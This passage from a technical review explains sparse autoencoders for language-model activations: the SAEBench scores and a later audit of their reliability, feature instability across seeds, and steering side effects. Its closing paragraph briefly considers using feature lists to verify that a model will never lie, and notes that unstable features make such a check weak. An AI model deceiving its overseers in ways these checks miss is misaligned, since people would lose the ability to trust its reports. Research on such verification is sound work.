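Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors without distinguishing the two questions in the table. R² stays steady under correlation because it doesn't measure how the factors are arranged among the codes. A method can therefore have an R² of 1 on correlated data and still mix every factor into every code.

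## The same questions about features found inside language models

Representations with far more codes than factors are normal in research on language models. When a language model reads a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that appears in many of these studies, the list has 2,304 numbers. Individual activations are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as thousands of codes, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each code will stand for one concept.

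Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. From the activations x, the encoder calculates the codes h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training lowers

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active codes, so most codes end up at exactly 0. TopK, a common variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest codes for each token. Each code has a column in W_D, which is the direction in which the code moves the activations. Researchers call a code together with its direction a feature.

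### What carries over from 2018

SAEs resemble disentanglement methods in several ways. They learn from unlabelled data, their designers choose how strong to make the sparsity penalty, researchers measure success with several competing scores, and the result depends on the random seed. But nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so researchers can calculate a score like DCI-D only for the few concepts that someone has labelled.

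Theorem 1 does not cover SAEs either, because it assumes independent, continuous factors. Most concepts are absent from most texts, and concepts such as jazz and music depend on each other. Sparsity is also an inductive bias that can rule out some alternative descriptions. Suppose two concepts never occur together, and each has a code that equals 1 when the concept is present. Rotating the two codes by 45° keeps all the information, but it makes both codes active for either concept and raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41.

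The same bias can favour a worse description, as in an example from Karvonen and colleagues. If an SAE learns one code for "pig" and another for "mammal", a text about a pig activates both. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal other than a pig", the text activates only one code and the penalty is lower, but the mammal code no longer responds to pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

### Eight scores for sparse autoencoders

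Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 codes. They compared them on eight scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can describe a code well enough to predict when it is active |
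| Sparse probing | how accurately one code, or a few, identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | how often a concept's main code fails where other codes take over |
| RAVEL | whether changing codes can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether deleting the codes for gender stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether deleting the codes for one class harms only that class's classifier |
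| Unlearning | whether suppressing codes removes knowledge of biology and spares the rest |

The scores ranked the designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first codes must also work as a smaller SAE, reconstructed the activations slightly worse than the best designs. But at the usual levels of sparsity, they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger SAEs reconstructed better but had more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the scores into one number because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

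Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, later audited six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The study trained four very different SAEs and measured how similarly the scores ranked them. The average Spearman correlation between scores was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, it was 0.08. Neither figure is precise, because each ranking covers only four models. But the pattern is what we would expect if scores agree mainly about large differences, which could also explain the high correlations of 2018. The scores agree least when someone is testing a small improvement to an existing design.

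Chanin trained each of the four similar SAEs with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measurements showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measurements, a different variant scored best with each seed.

For a test with known answers, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely an SAE's decoder matched the true directions:

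| Score | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 codes, on three kinds of task | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| TPP, deleting 10 codes | −0.03 |
| SCR, deleting 10 codes | 0.65 |
| SCR, deleting 500 codes | −0.64 |

Even with 10 codes deleted, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B with 500 codes deleted, SCR and TPP both fell over the course of training, as if training made an SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either metric. That weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five scores on which they did best. The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five.

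### How many features recur with another seed

The seed matters in a more direct way for SAEs than for VAEs, because people study and name individual features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 codes and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The comparison went as follows:

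1. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).
2. They did this separately for the encoder's directions and the decoder's.
3. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 codes on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The proportion of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

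Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has accepted this instability too readily and that researchers should routinely report consistency. Their score is MCC applied to the decoder directions of two runs, with cosines in place of correlations. TopK SAEs with 16,384 codes on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80, which is too high to be explained by chance. In the 768 dimensions of that model's activations, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16.

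The two results are largely compatible. If 70% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, although 30% of the features would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. Song and colleagues also used smaller SAEs and picked the settings with the highest consistency. The two papers do conflict on which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK, and Song and colleagues found the reverse.

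Consistency also depended on how often a feature was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average consistency across all features can therefore be high even when the rare ones change from run to run, and Song and colleagues point out that some rare features may be critical.

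A theorem also gives some reason for optimism. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k directions, and that no two different sets of k codes produce the same activations. Under those assumptions, enough varied examples determine the directions, up to order and scale. A suitable set of k × C(d, k)² examples is guaranteed to be enough, where d is the number of codes and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 examples for 16 codes with three active, but about 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 codes with 32 active. Fewer may be enough, but no real training run uses anywhere near 10²⁰⁰ examples.

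Consistency is also different from correctness. In artificial data with 80 true directions, SAEs with 160 codes matched the true directions well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because several codes could represent the same direction. Runs can also agree on an incorrect feature. If sparsity favours "mammal other than a pig", every run may learn it, and all of them would score well for consistency. UDR, the label-free ranking for VAEs, has the same weakness.

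### Features that persist, and SAEs that work alike without sharing them

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found more stability than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 codes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 codes matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for PCA.

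They explain this with a theorem. If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a small SAE that reconstructs them nearly as well as possible should recover the most common directions, and larger SAEs should add rarer ones. They give the example of someone who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree by a pavement every day. A single word for both saves space, but describing a tree alone then takes two words, "tree-by-pavement" and "no pavement", so separate words soon become the better choice.

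The result is compatible with low overlap between large SAEs, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the codes in the largest SAE. It is still unknown whether the other 98% would recur with a new seed.

Two SAEs can also do their job equally well and have few features in common. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B with ones trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the full-data level even with small samples. By the criterion of Paulo and Belrose, the share of features in common with the full-data SAE was much lower:

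| Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) | 2% | 17% | 29% |

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found reproducible features, just as it didn't identify disentangled VAEs in 2018. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and others that may explain much of the instability. Features that change with the seed tend to lie in small subspaces that recur across runs, as if every run found the plane that encodes an object's position but chose different axes for it.

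### Steering four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to the 2018 setting in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, where they chose the factors themselves. They generated 382,459 training sentences with a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then used the DCI scores to evaluate several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Modularity, informativeness and explicitness were high for every design, but completeness was low. A classifier for a concept generally kept improving until it used about ten codes. The Copied apple network shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

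If each code concerns one concept, changing it should affect only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the code most correlated with a concept, set it to five times its highest training value, and fed the decoded activations back into the language model. Classifiers on the final layer measured how much each concept changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the others. With nearly uncorrelated concepts, the averages were:

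| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between pairs of sentences) | 0.29 | 0.37 |

For a positive-sentiment code, the denominator covers eight values (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas). A selectivity of 0.29 therefore means that the average side effect is 43% as large as the intended effect. Steering two codes together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between codes didn't cause the side effects.

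The DCI scores missed this because they use only the values of the codes, which come from the encoder, while steering also depends on the decoder's directions. In Chanin's audit, shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE left its score on sparse probing, which also uses only the codes, unchanged at 0.86. Its score on RAVEL, which changes codes and measures the effect on the language model's answers, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

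The side effects are hard to dismiss because the test conditions made the concepts unusually easy to separate. The test was narrow, though, with only four concepts in artificial sentences, and five times the maximum is a strong intervention.

### Measuring whether single neurons are separate

Researchers can also measure how disentangled a language model's own activations are, without using an SAE. These activations scored worse than the SAEs in Mueller and colleagues' DCI tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that the best single activation in Gemma-2-2B identified a labelled concept with 65% accuracy, and that all their SAEs did significantly better.

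Both comparisons are biased towards the SAE because it has more candidates to choose from. An SAE with 65,536 codes has 28 times as many candidates as a layer with 2,304 activations, so its best code would probably score higher even if its codes were no purer on average. Joshi and colleagues found that extra codes can also inflate MCC and DCI-D.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons in vision models without using labelled concepts or an SAE. It collects the image regions that activate a neuron most strongly and, for each region, calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed (its activation times the connecting weight). It then groups similar patterns of contributions. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans should yield three groups, because different earlier neurons drive each response. The method splits the neuron into one subunit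 per group, and the subunits add up exactly to the original, so the network's output doesn't change.

The number of groups could measure how mixed a neuron is, but it covers only the neuron's strongest responses to the chosen images, and two groups could be two views of the same concept.

Bağcı and colleagues also rate older methods, listing PCA as stable between runs but ineffective at separating concepts, and the basic SAE as effective but unstable. Consistency is therefore worth reporting alongside a measure of how well a method separates concepts, not in place of one.

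### Features that are useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several. Similarly, the sum and difference of a square's two coordinates locate it in a picture as well as the coordinates themselves do.

On this view, researchers should judge a feature by testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists three checks. Deleting the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and its effects should match that concept and no other. A feature can pass all three even if it appears in only one training run. The review still advises researchers to report stability across seeds and to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true one.

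Song and colleagues reply that people must reinterpret unstable features after every run, and that explanations built on them are hard for others to check. Both sides have a point, and how much instability matters depends on the claim. Showing that a feature detects legal citations requires only a test of that feature, but showing that a model has no feature for deception requires a complete list of its features. Some researchers have hoped to use such lists to verify that a model will never lie. When a third of the features in one run are missing from eight others, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.
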